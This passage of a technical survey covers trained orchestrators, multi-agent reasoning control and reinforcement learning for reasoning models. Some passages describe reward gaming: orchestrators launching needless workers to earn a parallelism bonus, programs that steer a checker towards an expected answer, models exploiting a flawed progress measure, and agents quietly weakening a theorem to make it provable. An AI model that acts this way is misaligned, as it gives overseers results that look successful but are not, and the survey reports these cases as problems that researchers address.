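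Leaving the decision to the model risks underthinking. Anthropic warns that in long agent tasks at low effort, Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early. For Claude Fable 5.2, it advises that high effort already provides most of the gain, and that max effort often costs more for only a small improvement. It recommends that users test several settings on their own tasks and repeat the tests for each new model, because the same setting can produce a different amount of reasoning with a new model. These tests estimate the value of extra computation for a class of tasks, but the model still has to estimate it for each question.

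## Dividing work among many model calls

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and it tends to become less reliable as the window fills. This limits how much a single chain of thought can do. Rebuilding a program from its documentation, for example, may take a thousand model calls. A model that decides which calls to make is called an orchestrator, and the calls that do the work are called workers, or sub-agents.

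*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) divides the orchestrator's job into five decisions: when to start a worker, which worker to give a task to, how to communicate with it, how to combine the results, and when to stop. Suppose a user wants to know the minimum wage in 50 countries. The orchestrator could use one worker for all of them, one for each country, or something in between. It has to tell the workers whether to report hourly or monthly wages, and decide what to do when two sources disagree. If three countries are still missing, it has to decide whether to keep looking.

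People can write these decisions into a workflow, leave them to a general-purpose model inside a harness, or train a model to make them.

### Teams that people design

The contest pipelines o1-ioi and GenCluster made thousands of model calls, each at a set point in a procedure that people wrote. A fixed procedure suits olympiad problems, which all have the same format. For more varied work, designers often fix the workers' roles and let an orchestrator assign the tasks.

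In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, Lu, Tjoa and Cirac (2026) built a team of agents to translate a theorem from quantum physics into Lean. One agent searched Lean's library for useful results, another wrote proofs, another tidied the code, and a reviewer compared the formal statements with the published ones. The agents shared a blueprint, a readable outline of the whole argument with links to the code. The core of the project was about 62,000 lines long, and the recorded model calls for the whole library cost $20,206.

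The most serious mistakes were about what to prove. Early on, the agents added an assumption that made the theorem easier to prove but restricted it to a much smaller class of cases, and they built many later results on it. The proofs were correct, so Lean accepted them. The human supervisors noticed the problem when they read the blueprint, and the agents then reorganised the work themselves. Dividing the work makes this kind of error harder to spot, because an agent that sees only one lemma can't tell that the theorem it supports has changed.

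### Recursive Language Models

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model divide the work by writing a program. The harness stores the user's prompt as a variable in a Python session and shows the model only the prompt's length and a short extract. The model writes code to look at parts of the prompt, and the code can call a language model on any slice. The harness runs the code and shows the model a shortened version of the printed output. This repeats until the model puts its answer in a variable called Final.

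A model can make far more calls by writing a program than by requesting them one at a time. For example, comparing every pair of entries in a list of 1,000 requires 499,500 comparisons. A loop of a few lines can request them all, while no model could write out that many requests individually.

The table gives scores for GPT-5, with the cheaper GPT-5-mini handling the calls on slices. The first task is to answer questions from 1,000 documents, which together far exceed GPT-5's context window. OOLONG requires the model to classify nearly every entry in a long list, and OOLONG-Pairs requires it to consider nearly every pair of entries.

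| Method | 1,000 documents | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt in the context window | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Repeated summarising | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Prompt as a variable, no model calls from code | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Prompt as a variable, with model calls | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| The same, with up to three levels of calls | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

For the documents, nearly all the benefit comes from keeping the prompt outside the context window. An ordinary coding agent with the prompt saved in a file scored slightly higher, at 94.0. Model calls made from code matter much more for OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs, where the model has to interpret many entries. But with another model, Qwen3-Coder, these calls lowered accuracy on questions about a code repository from 66% to 56%.

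Costs were also hard to predict. A run on OOLONG with one level of calls cost $0.43 on average, with a standard deviation of $0.85, so at least one run must have cost more than four times the average.

GPT-5 had no special training for this harness. Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 successful runs by a much larger model, and this training improved its results by a median of 28.3% across four tasks. They trained it only to direct the work because they judged that answering a question about a slice takes only ordinary reasoning ability.

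### Agentic meta-reasoning

A model that controls a long run usually makes each decision in a single call, after rereading the run's full history. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tests whether the model does better with a more deliberate procedure called agentic meta-reasoning. People fix a cycle of four stages, and a general-purpose model decides what to do in each.

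Suppose the task is to prove a theorem, and a worker has returned a promising proof with one doubtful lemma. In the first stage, Assess, the controller reads the proof and updates a short account of the run, noting that the lemma is unverified. In Propose, it lists possible next steps, such as checking the lemma, repairing it or trying another approach. The harness withholds the remaining budget during this stage so that the controller won't leave out good options that need a lot of computation. In Evaluate, the harness reveals the budget, and the controller picks the option that seems most worth the computation it would use. The model makes this judgement about the value of computation in words, without a formula. In Dispatch, it writes the workers' instructions and chooses which earlier results each one will see.

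All the workers' outputs stay in a memory that the controller can consult at any stage. The controller has to choose its final answer from this memory rather than write a new one.

For comparison, Dahal and colleagues built a Direct Control Agent with the same workers and the same possible actions. It chooses each action in one call, based on the full history of the run. Both systems pay for their control decisions from the same budget. If b_t is the number of calls left at the start of cycle t, then

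b_(t+1) = b_t − c_t − w_t

where c_t is the number of calls the controller makes in that cycle and w_t is the number the workers make. Suppose the budget is 100 calls and each cycle launches four workers that take one call each. The direct controller uses one call per decision, so it can afford 20 cycles and 80 worker calls. If the four stages take six calls in total, the budget covers only 10 cycles and 40 worker calls. The better decisions have to make up for half the work.

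With large budgets, they did. The table shows scores under direct control and then under meta-reasoning. The budget was 1,200 calls for ProgramBench, where the system has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read, and 100 for the other three benchmarks: olympiad proofs, the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and LongCoT-mini, a set of problems that take many easy steps.

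| Model | Olympiad proofs | ARC-AGI-2 | LongCoT-mini | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7 → 91.3 | 77.5 → 84.2 | 53.5 → 62.7 | 46.9 → 48.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3 → 94.6 | 75.8 → 79.2 | 64.7 → 65.1 | 63.7 → 71.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.0 → 80.2 | 77.5 → 80.0 | 65.3 → 66.5 | 65.3 → 67.2 |

Meta-reasoning scored higher in all 12 comparisons. Its average gain was between 3.6 and 4.2 points on each of the first three benchmarks, and 3.8 on ProgramBench. Several of the individual gains were small, and there were only 30 proof problems.

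OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, scored 58.0% on ProgramBench with GPT-5.5, 13.5 points below meta-reasoning. But direct control also beat Codex by 5.7 points, so the four-stage design accounts for at most 7.8 points of the lead. Recursive Language Models scored below direct control in all nine comparisons on the other benchmarks. Those problems are probably too short to benefit much from keeping the prompt outside the context window.

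Meta-reasoning sometimes did worse than direct control at smaller budgets. With 400 calls on ProgramBench, Opus 4.8 scored 56.6% with meta-reasoning and 62.7% with direct control. Meta-reasoning was also slightly behind with GPT-5.5 at that budget, but its score rose from 64.1% to 71.5% as the budget tripled, while direct control stayed at about 64%.

Part of the reason is that direct control often stopped early. With GPT-5.5, it used only about 18% of its 1,200 calls on ProgramBench, whereas meta-reasoning used about 90% or more with every model. A hand-written instruction may contribute to this difference. In the text-benchmark version, the Assess prompt tells the controller to continue by default and to recommend stopping only if it would stake the run on an answer. Early stopping isn't the whole explanation, though, because Opus 4.8 under direct control gained only 2.6 points when its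 calls rose from 376 to 768.

Dahal and colleagues also examined whether each run had found a correct answer and whether the controller then submitted it. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of runs that produced a correct proof was 20 percentage points higher under meta-reasoning. The meta-reasoning controller also judged proofs much better than the workers did. Given a correct and an incorrect proof, it ranked the correct one higher 88% of the time, compared with 55% for the workers' own confidence ratings, which is little better than chance. But meta-reasoning didn't always choose better among its final candidates. On chess problems it did worse than direct control, apparently because it kept reconsidering correct answers.

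The experiment doesn't show which part of the design helps. Unlike direct control, meta-reasoning has four stages, a short account of the run, and access to memory while it deliberates. The short account alone might explain much of the gain. On the longest proof runs, the direct controller had to reread over a million characters of history, while the account was at most tens of thousands of characters long. Dahal and colleagues suspect that this difference in length matters but did not test it. They also gave both systems the same limit on calls, but calls differ in length, so the results don't show which system is better for the same money or time.

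In programming contests, OpenAI had dropped much of its hand-built control as its models improved. Here, hand-written structure improved three strong models without any training. All three now have successors, which may need less of this help.

### How Moonshot trained Agent Swarm

The Chinese company Moonshot trained its model to act as an orchestrator. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes a system called Agent Swarm, in which the orchestrator creates workers as needed and runs them in parallel.

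Moonshot trained the orchestrator by reinforcement learning and kept the workers fixed. If both had been learning, it would have been hard to tell which was responsible for a result, since a run can succeed even if one worker makes a mistake, or fail even if most of them do well. With fixed workers, the orchestrator can treat their answers like search results or other outside information. To save computation, Moonshot started with small models as workers and switched to larger ones later.

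The reward for a run is

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

where r_perf measures the quality of the final result. The other two terms address two bad habits. An orchestrator that has never used workers well may do everything itself, and then it never finds out what workers could do. Moonshot calls this serial collapse. The term r_parallel counters it by rewarding the orchestrator for creating workers. But the orchestrator can exploit this by launching lots of workers with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards it for subtasks that workers actually complete.

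During training, Moonshot gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so that eventually only the result counts. To see why, suppose both are 0.1 and each of the three terms is at most 1. An orchestrator that answers an easy question by itself earns 1. If it first launches some unnecessary workers and they all finish, it earns up to 1.2 for the same answer. The extra terms encourage the orchestrator to try parallel work, but if they stayed, they would teach it to use workers even for easy questions. The orchestrator in *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) also learns from a reward that combines correctness with terms for format, parallel calls and efficiency.

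Moonshot also limits the length of each run in a way that favours parallel work. It counts what it calls critical steps:

critical steps = Σ_t (S_main,t + max_i S_sub,i,t)

For each stage, the measure adds the orchestrator's own steps, usually one, to the steps of the slowest worker. If three workers take 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage counts as 31 steps, although the total is 53. Splitting the longest job into two of 15 steps reduces the count to 16. Adding ten more workers that take 5 steps each doesn't change the count. The measure therefore tracks how long the user waits rather than how much computation the run uses.

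The training tasks included searches across many sources and work with very long documents. A single agent could hardly finish these tasks within its step limit. The prompts didn't tell the model to use workers.

Agent Swarm scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, compared with 60.6% for the same model as a single agent. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts, it scored 79.0% compared with the single agent's 72.7%, and it reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast. However, the single agent reached 74.9% on BrowseComp when the harness discarded its history each time the context overflowed. Most of the 17.8-point gain may therefore come from avoiding an overfull context, which doesn't require an orchestrator. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the training from the effect of having workers.

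Running many workers at once doesn't guarantee a faster result. *SwarmBench* (2026) compares how well models orchestrate workers, and measures speedup as the time the work would take in sequence divided by the time it took. If three parallel workers need 10, 10 and 40 minutes, the speedup is 1.5, and if they need 20 minutes each, it is 3. Kimi K2.5 ran the most workers in parallel, but Gemini 3 Flash achieved the largest speedup with a moderate number.

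### Trained orchestrators and fixed workflows

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) test training more directly in *DynaFlow*. Their main agent can answer a question itself or write a JavaScript program that assigns parts of it to workers. They trained this agent on 2,257 examples from a stronger model and then on 712 of the best. To choose these, another model rejected programs that passed on unproven claims as facts, steered a checker towards an expected answer, or failed to give workers the information they needed. The workers used Qwen3.5-27B without further training throughout.

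When the agent had to use workers, training raised its accuracy on 688 questions from 75.9% to 88.1%. When it could choose whether to use them, training raised accuracy from 65.1% to 87.9%, and the trained agent answered 47% of the questions without a workflow. On the five mathematics and science benchmarks, the untrained model did worse with delegation, answering 397 of 488 questions correctly by itself but only 359 when it had to use workers. After training, it answered 439 correctly when it had to use workers. Runs without a valid final answer counted as wrong, so some of the improvement may come from learning to use the interface.

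The trained orchestrator's advantage over a fixed workflow is hard to judge from the overall scores. AFlow, which searches for a good workflow in advance, scored 76.5%, but its workflows had no web search, and Li and colleagues reused published ones without searching for new ones to suit these questions. Nearly all of the difference comes from HotpotQA, whose questions require looking things up. On the other five benchmarks, AFlow answered 432 questions correctly, 7 fewer than the trained orchestrator, and a single model that criticised and revised its own answers got 435.

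In *E³-ORCH*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared systems that all had the same workers and tools. Their orchestrator, a 7-billion-parameter model, sets an intermediate goal, plans the subtasks, sends them to workers, and uses the results to set the next goal. With GPT-5-mini as the workers, it scored 45.7% on GAIA, a benchmark of practical research questions. AutoGen, an untrained framework in which agents cooperate through conversation, scored 31.7%, and the best of the other trained orchestrators scored 43.1%. Across all the benchmarks, their orchestrator beat the strongest rival by 0.7 to 3.8 points. Training the orchestrator thus seems to matter much more than which of the better training methods is used.

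Liu and colleagues trained the orchestrator by reinforcement learning on branching runs. They take a finished run, return to one of its goals or plans, generate a different one, and continue from there to a new answer. Because the branches share the same history, a difference in results says more about that one decision. A decision with k successes in n continuations earns the reward

1 − B(k+1, 2n−k+2) / B(k+1, n−k+1)

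where B is the beta function. This is the estimated probability that the decision is better than one with no successes in n attempts. One success in one attempt earns 0.83, while four out of four earn 0.996, so the orchestrator gets more credit when there is more evidence. Ordinary separate runs gave worse results, lowering the average score on research questions from 14.2% to 10.0% with weaker workers. A separate reward favours decisions that lead to cheaper runs than their alternatives. Without it, accuracy fell only slightly, but the workers used 24% to 82% more tokens.

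Workers can also supply information for training the orchestrator. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), a worker that runs into trouble can ask the orchestrator to change its tools or other arrangements without restarting. The training method traces each request back to the decision that made it necessary. The method raised the success rate of small orchestrators by an average of 10.0% over existing training methods.

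### Learning when to stop

Zhang reviewed 84 works published up to 4 May 2026 and found examples of training for four of the five decisions. None of the works explicitly used reinforcement learning to train the decision to stop. Runs ended when an outside check accepted the answer or when they reached a fixed limit. Zhang suggests adding a stop action to an orchestrator and rewarding it for the result, with a deduction for the resources used.

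In *AORCHESTRA* (February 2026), Ruan, Xu and colleagues gave their orchestrator only two actions, delegating a subtask or finishing. They trained it to copy expert runs, including the point at which the expert finished. This training improved its results on GAIA by 11.51%, but most of what it learned was how to divide and describe the work.

Later systems have come closer to what Zhang proposed. Liu and colleagues' orchestrator decides after each goal whether to continue, and its training takes cost into account. But the rewards apply to its goals and plans, so it learns when to stop only indirectly. DynaFlow trains only the agent's first response to a question, so the later decision to stop is untrained.

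*Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (July 2026) trains stopping as a separate decision, using ordinary prediction rather than reinforcement learning. One model plans a set of calls. Each time a call finishes, a second model, trained on recorded runs, estimates how much better it would be to stop than to run the rest of the plan, counting both accuracy and time. If three of five workers have returned the same answer, and in similar runs the last two rarely changed the result, the estimate will favour stopping. Because the method compares stopping with running the whole remaining plan, it looks more than one step ahead. But it can only cut a plan short, so it can't launch a sixth worker if all five have failed.

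Other designers have a fixed program decide when to stop. In *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026), a program checks in a set order for several signs that further work is pointless, and the last check ends the loop regardless of the others. In *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026), the agent can propose to finish, but it must submit evidence that it has done the task, and an ordinary program checks that evidence before the run can end.

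## Why control is hard to learn

An orchestrator that gives up too early and one that assigns its workers the wrong tasks can both end with a wrong answer and a reward of zero. The reward comes once, after hundreds of decisions, and gives almost no information about any one of them. This helps explain why so few systems train the decision to stop, and it makes most other control decisions hard to learn too.

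### Too few successes

GRPO, the method that trained DeepSeek-R1, teaches a model nothing when all its attempts at a question fail or all succeed. When each attempt succeeds with probability w, a group of G attempts contains at least one success and one failure with probability

1 − (1 − w)^G − w^G

With 16 attempts and a success rate of 1%, about 15% of groups are useful. The model learns nothing from the other 85%. The table gives the share for other success rates.

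| Success rate per attempt | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 81.5% |
| 50% | 99.2% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 7.7% | 14.9% |

Larger groups are a solution, but they take a lot of compute. At a success rate of 1%, making 90% of the groups useful would take about 230 attempts per question.

These figures may also explain why learning can start suddenly. As the success rate rises from 0.1% to 10%, the share of useful groups of 16 rises about fiftyfold, so each improvement gives the model more to learn from. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), several models made little progress on programming tasks for a long period and then improved abruptly. The paper presents this pattern as evidence that reinforcement learning can discover new procedures. But the growing share of useful groups could produce the same jump even if the model were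 only becoming more reliable at something it could already do once in a thousand attempts.

NVIDIA's contest model Nano-CC gained little from reinforcement learning. It was first trained to imitate 1.2 million reasoning traces from a stronger model, which raised its average single-attempt score at IOI 2025 from 21.7% to 46.7%. Reinforcement learning with 16 attempts per problem then raised the score only to 48.5%. Ficek and colleagues suggest that the gain was small because imitation had already made the model strong, it could learn only from problems where some attempts succeeded and others failed, and each attempt received a single reward after up to 255,000 tokens of reasoning. The version they kept had trained for 39 reinforcement learning steps, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so a longer run might have achieved more.

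Imitation was the most effective remedy in this experiment. Without it, 30 steps of reinforcement learning raised the original model's score only from 21.7% to 24.9%. But imitation requires a better model to copy. Another way to get some early successes is to use simpler variants of hard problems, as AlphaProof does.

Hints are less promising so far. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems that it almost never solved, and supplied the physical set-up of each problem in five ways. The hints changed the model's behaviour during training, but they did not clearly improve its results on new problems compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. The experiment was small, so larger ones might turn out differently.

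### The step not taken

Even a group of runs with both successes and failures doesn't show which decisions made the difference. Zhang points out that if a training method spreads one reward evenly over a run, each decision's share becomes harder to distinguish from noise as the run gets longer. A run also shows only the results of the steps taken, so if an orchestrator launches a worker, nobody sees what would have happened without it.

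Comparing past runs can give the wrong answer about whether workers help. Suppose an orchestrator answers easy questions by itself and gets 90% right, and launches workers for hard questions and gets 40% right. Workers then seem to lower the success rate by 50 percentage points. But if the orchestrator would have gotten only 20% of the hard questions right by itself, workers raise the success rate on those questions by 20 points. Collecting more of the same records would not reveal this, because they include no hard questions attempted without workers.

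The most direct remedy is to return to the same point in a run and try the alternative, as Liu and colleagues did with their branching runs. Judging 50 decisions this way, with two options each and four continuations per option, takes 400 partial runs for a single question. Training a network to estimate how the team would have scored if one agent had acted differently takes less compute, but the network also needs data from the alternatives. Moonshot avoided part of the problem by training only the orchestrator and keeping its workers fixed.

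Comparing successes with failures on the same question provides some credit assignment without extra runs. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, studied this in an artificial language in which a small model reduces a string of letters to a single letter. One rule might replace "dff" with "b", for example. The reward depends only on the format and the final letter, so an attempt can succeed despite an invalid step, but a program can check every step afterwards. If n of G attempts succeed, GRPO changes the probability of a habit roughly in proportion to

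k₊/n − k₋/(G − n)

where k₊ and k₋ are the numbers of successes and failures that contain the habit. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed. A valid shortcut appears in 3 successes and 3 failures, which gives 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so GRPO makes it more likely. An invalid shortcut appears in 2 successes and 9 failures, which gives 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so GRPO makes it less likely. A model that only imitated its own successful attempts would copy both shortcuts.

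In the experiment, imitation produced many invalid shortcuts, while GRPO kept them rare. But GRPO's comparison only measures association, so it also credits useless habits that happen to accompany success.

### Near misses that score zero

Learning by trial and improvement works best when a small change in a strategy causes a small change in its score. OpenCog's reasoner evolved programs that each encoded an inference strategy, and Nil Geisweiller observed that one strategy might prove nothing while a tiny variation proved the target completely. The first strategy gets the same score as a useless one, so the score doesn't show that it is close to working.

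The same thing happens in make 24. Given 4, 7, 8, 8, an attempt might get down to 4 and 6 and then add them instead of multiplying. Only its last step is wrong, but it gets the same low reward as an attempt that starts with 4 × 7 = 28, after which 24 can't be reached.

Geisweiller proposes learning a measure of success for strategies that are only partly successful. AlphaProof's estimate of the number of tactics remaining does something similar for unfinished proofs. The measure has to be accurate as well as smooth. Distance from 24 changes gradually, but it wrongly ranks 28, 8, 8 above 1, 4, 7. A model may also learn to exploit the measure's errors, which was one of DeepSeek's reasons for giving up scores for individual steps.

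### Steps that are correct but irrelevant

Once a theorem prover has found a proof, its clauses can be labeled by whether the proof needed them, and Suda's networks learn from these labels. A system that can't determine whether it has answered the question has no such labels to learn from.

In *Learning and logic*, an essay on the explanatory website Arbital, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers statements too complex for anyone to check. A learner called P assigns probabilities to logical sentences, and another called A looks for inconsistencies among them. Suppose P assigns 60% to X, 30% to "X and Y", and 10% to "X and not Y". The last two should add up to 60% but add up to only 40%, so A earns a reward for finding the error and P receives a penalty.

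A is in effect the system's inference control. P could ignore the structure of the sentences and only track the constraints that A has identified. A's choice of queries would then determine everything the system works out. Good choices can save a lot of work. Suppose P gives a high probability to a property holding for 0, and to the rule that if it holds for any number it holds for the next, but a low probability to its holding for 1,000,000. Checking every neighbouring pair of numbers could take a million queries. If A starts with 500,000 and keeps halving the range, it can find a neighbouring pair that P treats differently in about 20 queries.

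But nothing in the game makes A ask useful questions. P will always have some inconsistencies, so A can keep earning rewards from sentences nobody cares about. Training then makes P consistent only on the kinds of questions A prefers. Christiano calls this the scheme's most important deficiency and says that without a correction "the whole thing is useless".

Christiano suggests giving A more reward when an error is large and when P's probabilities closely link the sentence to the target question. But P's probabilities may miss the connection between a crucial lemma and the target, and then A gets no reward for asking about the lemma. He also considers training a separate relevance score and favouring simple sentences, but finds no principled reason to expect either to solve the problem. Where a system can solve and check at least some problems, learning from finished proofs is still the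 better-tested remedy.

### New strategies or better use of old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new strategies or only makes it use the ones it already has more reliably. They usually compare the trained model with its base model, the version before reinforcement learning. They measure pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

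Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 80% of the time and never solves the second. Its average accuracy has risen from 16% to 40%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

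Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than the same model after reinforcement learning when both had 128 attempts per problem. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success, since one of them produced at least one correct chain of thought for 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models reasoned only in ways the base models already could, whereas imitating a stronger model could add new ones.

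Later results on standard problems mostly agree. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model solved only after training, and found that the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points, but the base model solved more problems with 64 attempts. Yang compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they started from. Problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts contributed at most 2.1 points to the gain on any test set, after subtracting the reverse cases. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, just 3.5% still qualified after further sampling or reading.

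Most of the gain from training can come from a small share of the tokens. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) raised a small model's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3% by training it. They also had the base model write the solutions but used the trained model's next token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%. Making the base model start with "Alright" raised its accuracy to 13.2%. With 256 attempts, the two models together solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model alone solved 61.4%, although running both models takes more computation.

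Abdulsalam and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that training can produce new strategies. In their harder problems, the ordinary sequence of steps exceeded the token limit, so the model usually needed shortcuts. The base model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups with 1,024 attempts each, but after training it solved some with 16 attempts each.

A repeat of the experiment used Qwen3-4B, a general language model, to simplify logic circuits. In four groups of 40 circuits that were too long for the ordinary method, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 with 16 attempts. Before reinforcement learning, it had rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts. Every solution used a valid shortcut that combined several steps. One shortcut, which was neither demonstrated nor required during training, worked on 7 of the 9 circuits where the model could use it.

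Even 1,024 failures don't prove that a strategy is absent, because they are compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.3%. The two sides' results are easier to reconcile if a new strategy can consist of familiar parts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves solvable sub-tasks until the model can combine them in ways it couldn't before. If a problem takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, it succeeds about once in 55 million attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about once in 13. Greater reliability at each step is therefore enough to let the model solve a problem that was out of reach in practice.

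Losses on some problems can also hide gains on others. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers. They followed problems that a base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. On two benchmarks, most of the training after the fifth pass through the problems was harmful. By the twentieth pass, average pass@1 had risen only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 had fallen from 75.2% to 70.6%.

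Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, explains how rare solutions disappear during training. If the base model solves a problem 0.2% of the time, it has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, but 98.4% of training groups of eight attempts contain no success. Those groups provide no training signal for the problem, so they don't directly reward wrong answers, but training on easier problems changes the model and can make the rare solution rarer. Zhou samples the base model first and, on problems where it has no early success, keeps the trained model close to it. This improved both single-attempt accuracy and pass@256 compared with ordinary GRPO.

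Chen and colleagues instead concentrate training on problems with few or no successes. Their method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, doesn't depend on differences within a group of attempts, so the model learns which attempts to avoid even when every attempt fails. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Training | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
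|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 64.5 | 96.2 | 7.4 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 77.5 | 93.0 | 10.8 | 46.7 |
| Boundary gating | 75.6 | 96.6 | 9.9 | 63.3 |

The method keeps most of GRPO's improvement on single attempts and avoids its loss at 256 attempts. On AIME 2025, the 10-point gain over the base model amounts to only three problems.

Using old strategies better is already valuable for inference control, because a controller chooses among familiar steps. The loss of variety matters most when a fixed program, such as GenCluster, generates many attempts and selects among them. A model that has become more accurate on single attempts may give such a program fewer correct answers to find.

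### New budgets and new subjects

A model may learn habits that suit only the token limit it trained under. Yang found that when models had 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in their scores came from how often they finished in time. One test used problems on which the trained models had done better than their base models at 4,000 tokens. The trained models scored 68% at that limit and the base models scored 44%, but the base models reached 80% with 64,000 tokens. Much of the trained models' advantage had come from finishing within the limit.

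Training with a long token limit can instead teach a model to write longer solutions. Polaris-1.7B learned to do this and ran out of tokens more often than its base model, even at the limit used in training. Yang recommends comparing a trained model with its base only at or above that limit.

*Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) tries to train control that works at any budget. It divides a chain of thought into episodes and measures cumulative regret, which adds up how far the model's success rate falls short of the best achievable rate after each episode. Suppose the best achievable rates after one, two and three episodes are 50%, 70% and 80%. A model that reaches 40%, 65% and 80% has a regret of 0.1 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.15. One that reaches 0%, 0% and 80% has a regret of 1.2. A reward for the final answer alone would be the same for both models, but only the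 first is useful if the budget runs out after two episodes. Rewarding progress during the chain of thought favours the first model.

In *E3*, Setlur et al. (2026) train a model to keep exploring when it has more tokens. They start from tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing one, use failed attempts to encourage longer searches, and raise problem difficulty and the token limit together. The resulting 1.7-billion-parameter model kept improving up to twice its training limit and had a higher pass@k than its base model. Yang's comparison is less favourable, because the model's whole gain on physics at the training limit came from finishing more often. *Learn to Explore In-Context via Reinforcement Learning* warns that simply rewarding length leads to degenerate behaviour, so it isn't a substitute for this kind of training.

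Control learned in one subject can help in another, but the gains are modest. Nearly all the models in Yang's study had trained on little or no physics. Among the 16 whose base models usually finished within the limit, reliability on physics problems rose by about 3 percentage points on average. On competition mathematics, the gain was about 8 points for a slightly different group of models that met the same condition.

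Skills can also transfer to longer problems of the same kind. *Composition-RL* (2026) links two problems so that the model needs the answer to the first to solve the second. A model with 4 billion parameters reached 69.4% accuracy on chains of three problems after training on these pairs, compared with 40.3% when trained on the original problems.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *StyleBench*, tested whether a model could learn to choose a reasoning style for each question. The five styles included ordinary chain of thought, a shorter version called Chain of Draft, and two that explore alternatives. They trained one selector, based on Qwen-7B-Instruct, to imitate labels derived from tests of the five styles. They trained the other with GRPO, rewarding correct answers and penalizing token use. The table gives accuracy in percent.

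| Choice of style | AIME | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | Game of 24 | LogiQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Chain of Draft | 25.6 | 81.2 | 92.8 | 22.8 | 47.8 | 54.0 |
| Best fixed style for each task | 25.6 | 81.2 | 92.8 | 24.4 | 51.8 | 55.2 |
| Selector trained by imitation | 24.6 | 79.4 | 92.6 | 21.6 | 48.5 | 53.3 |
| Selector trained with GRPO | 27.6 | 83.4 | 94.5 | 34.4 | 54.2 | 58.8 |

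The imitation selector did slightly worse than using Chain of Draft for everything. Guo and colleagues found that it had learned only shallow preferences for certain styles. The GRPO selector beat even the best fixed style for each task, but unlike the imitation selector, it could invent new styles, because its reward included a bonus for correct answers in styles outside the original five. That may explain much of its 10-point lead on the game of 24. A fair comparison of imitation with reinforcement learning would give both selectors the same choice of styles, and a test of transfer would use a kind of task that neither had trained on.

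## Cost, termination and correctness when control is learned

Test results for a trained controller do not prove that it will choose well on the next problem. A fixed part of the system can still enforce some guarantees, whatever steps the controller chooses.

### Checking a finished proof

Correctness is the easiest guarantee to keep. A proof in Lean spells out every inference, and a small program called the kernel checks each one against the rules of Lean's logic. The check is the same however the proof was found, so a prover that spends a week on dead ends still can't get a false theorem accepted. AlphaProof relied on this check both in training and for its final results.

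*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an agent that searched for proofs of 353 formal statements of problems collected from the mathematician Paul Erdős and settled nine. The other 344 searches used computation but didn't leave mathematicians with doubtful proofs to read.

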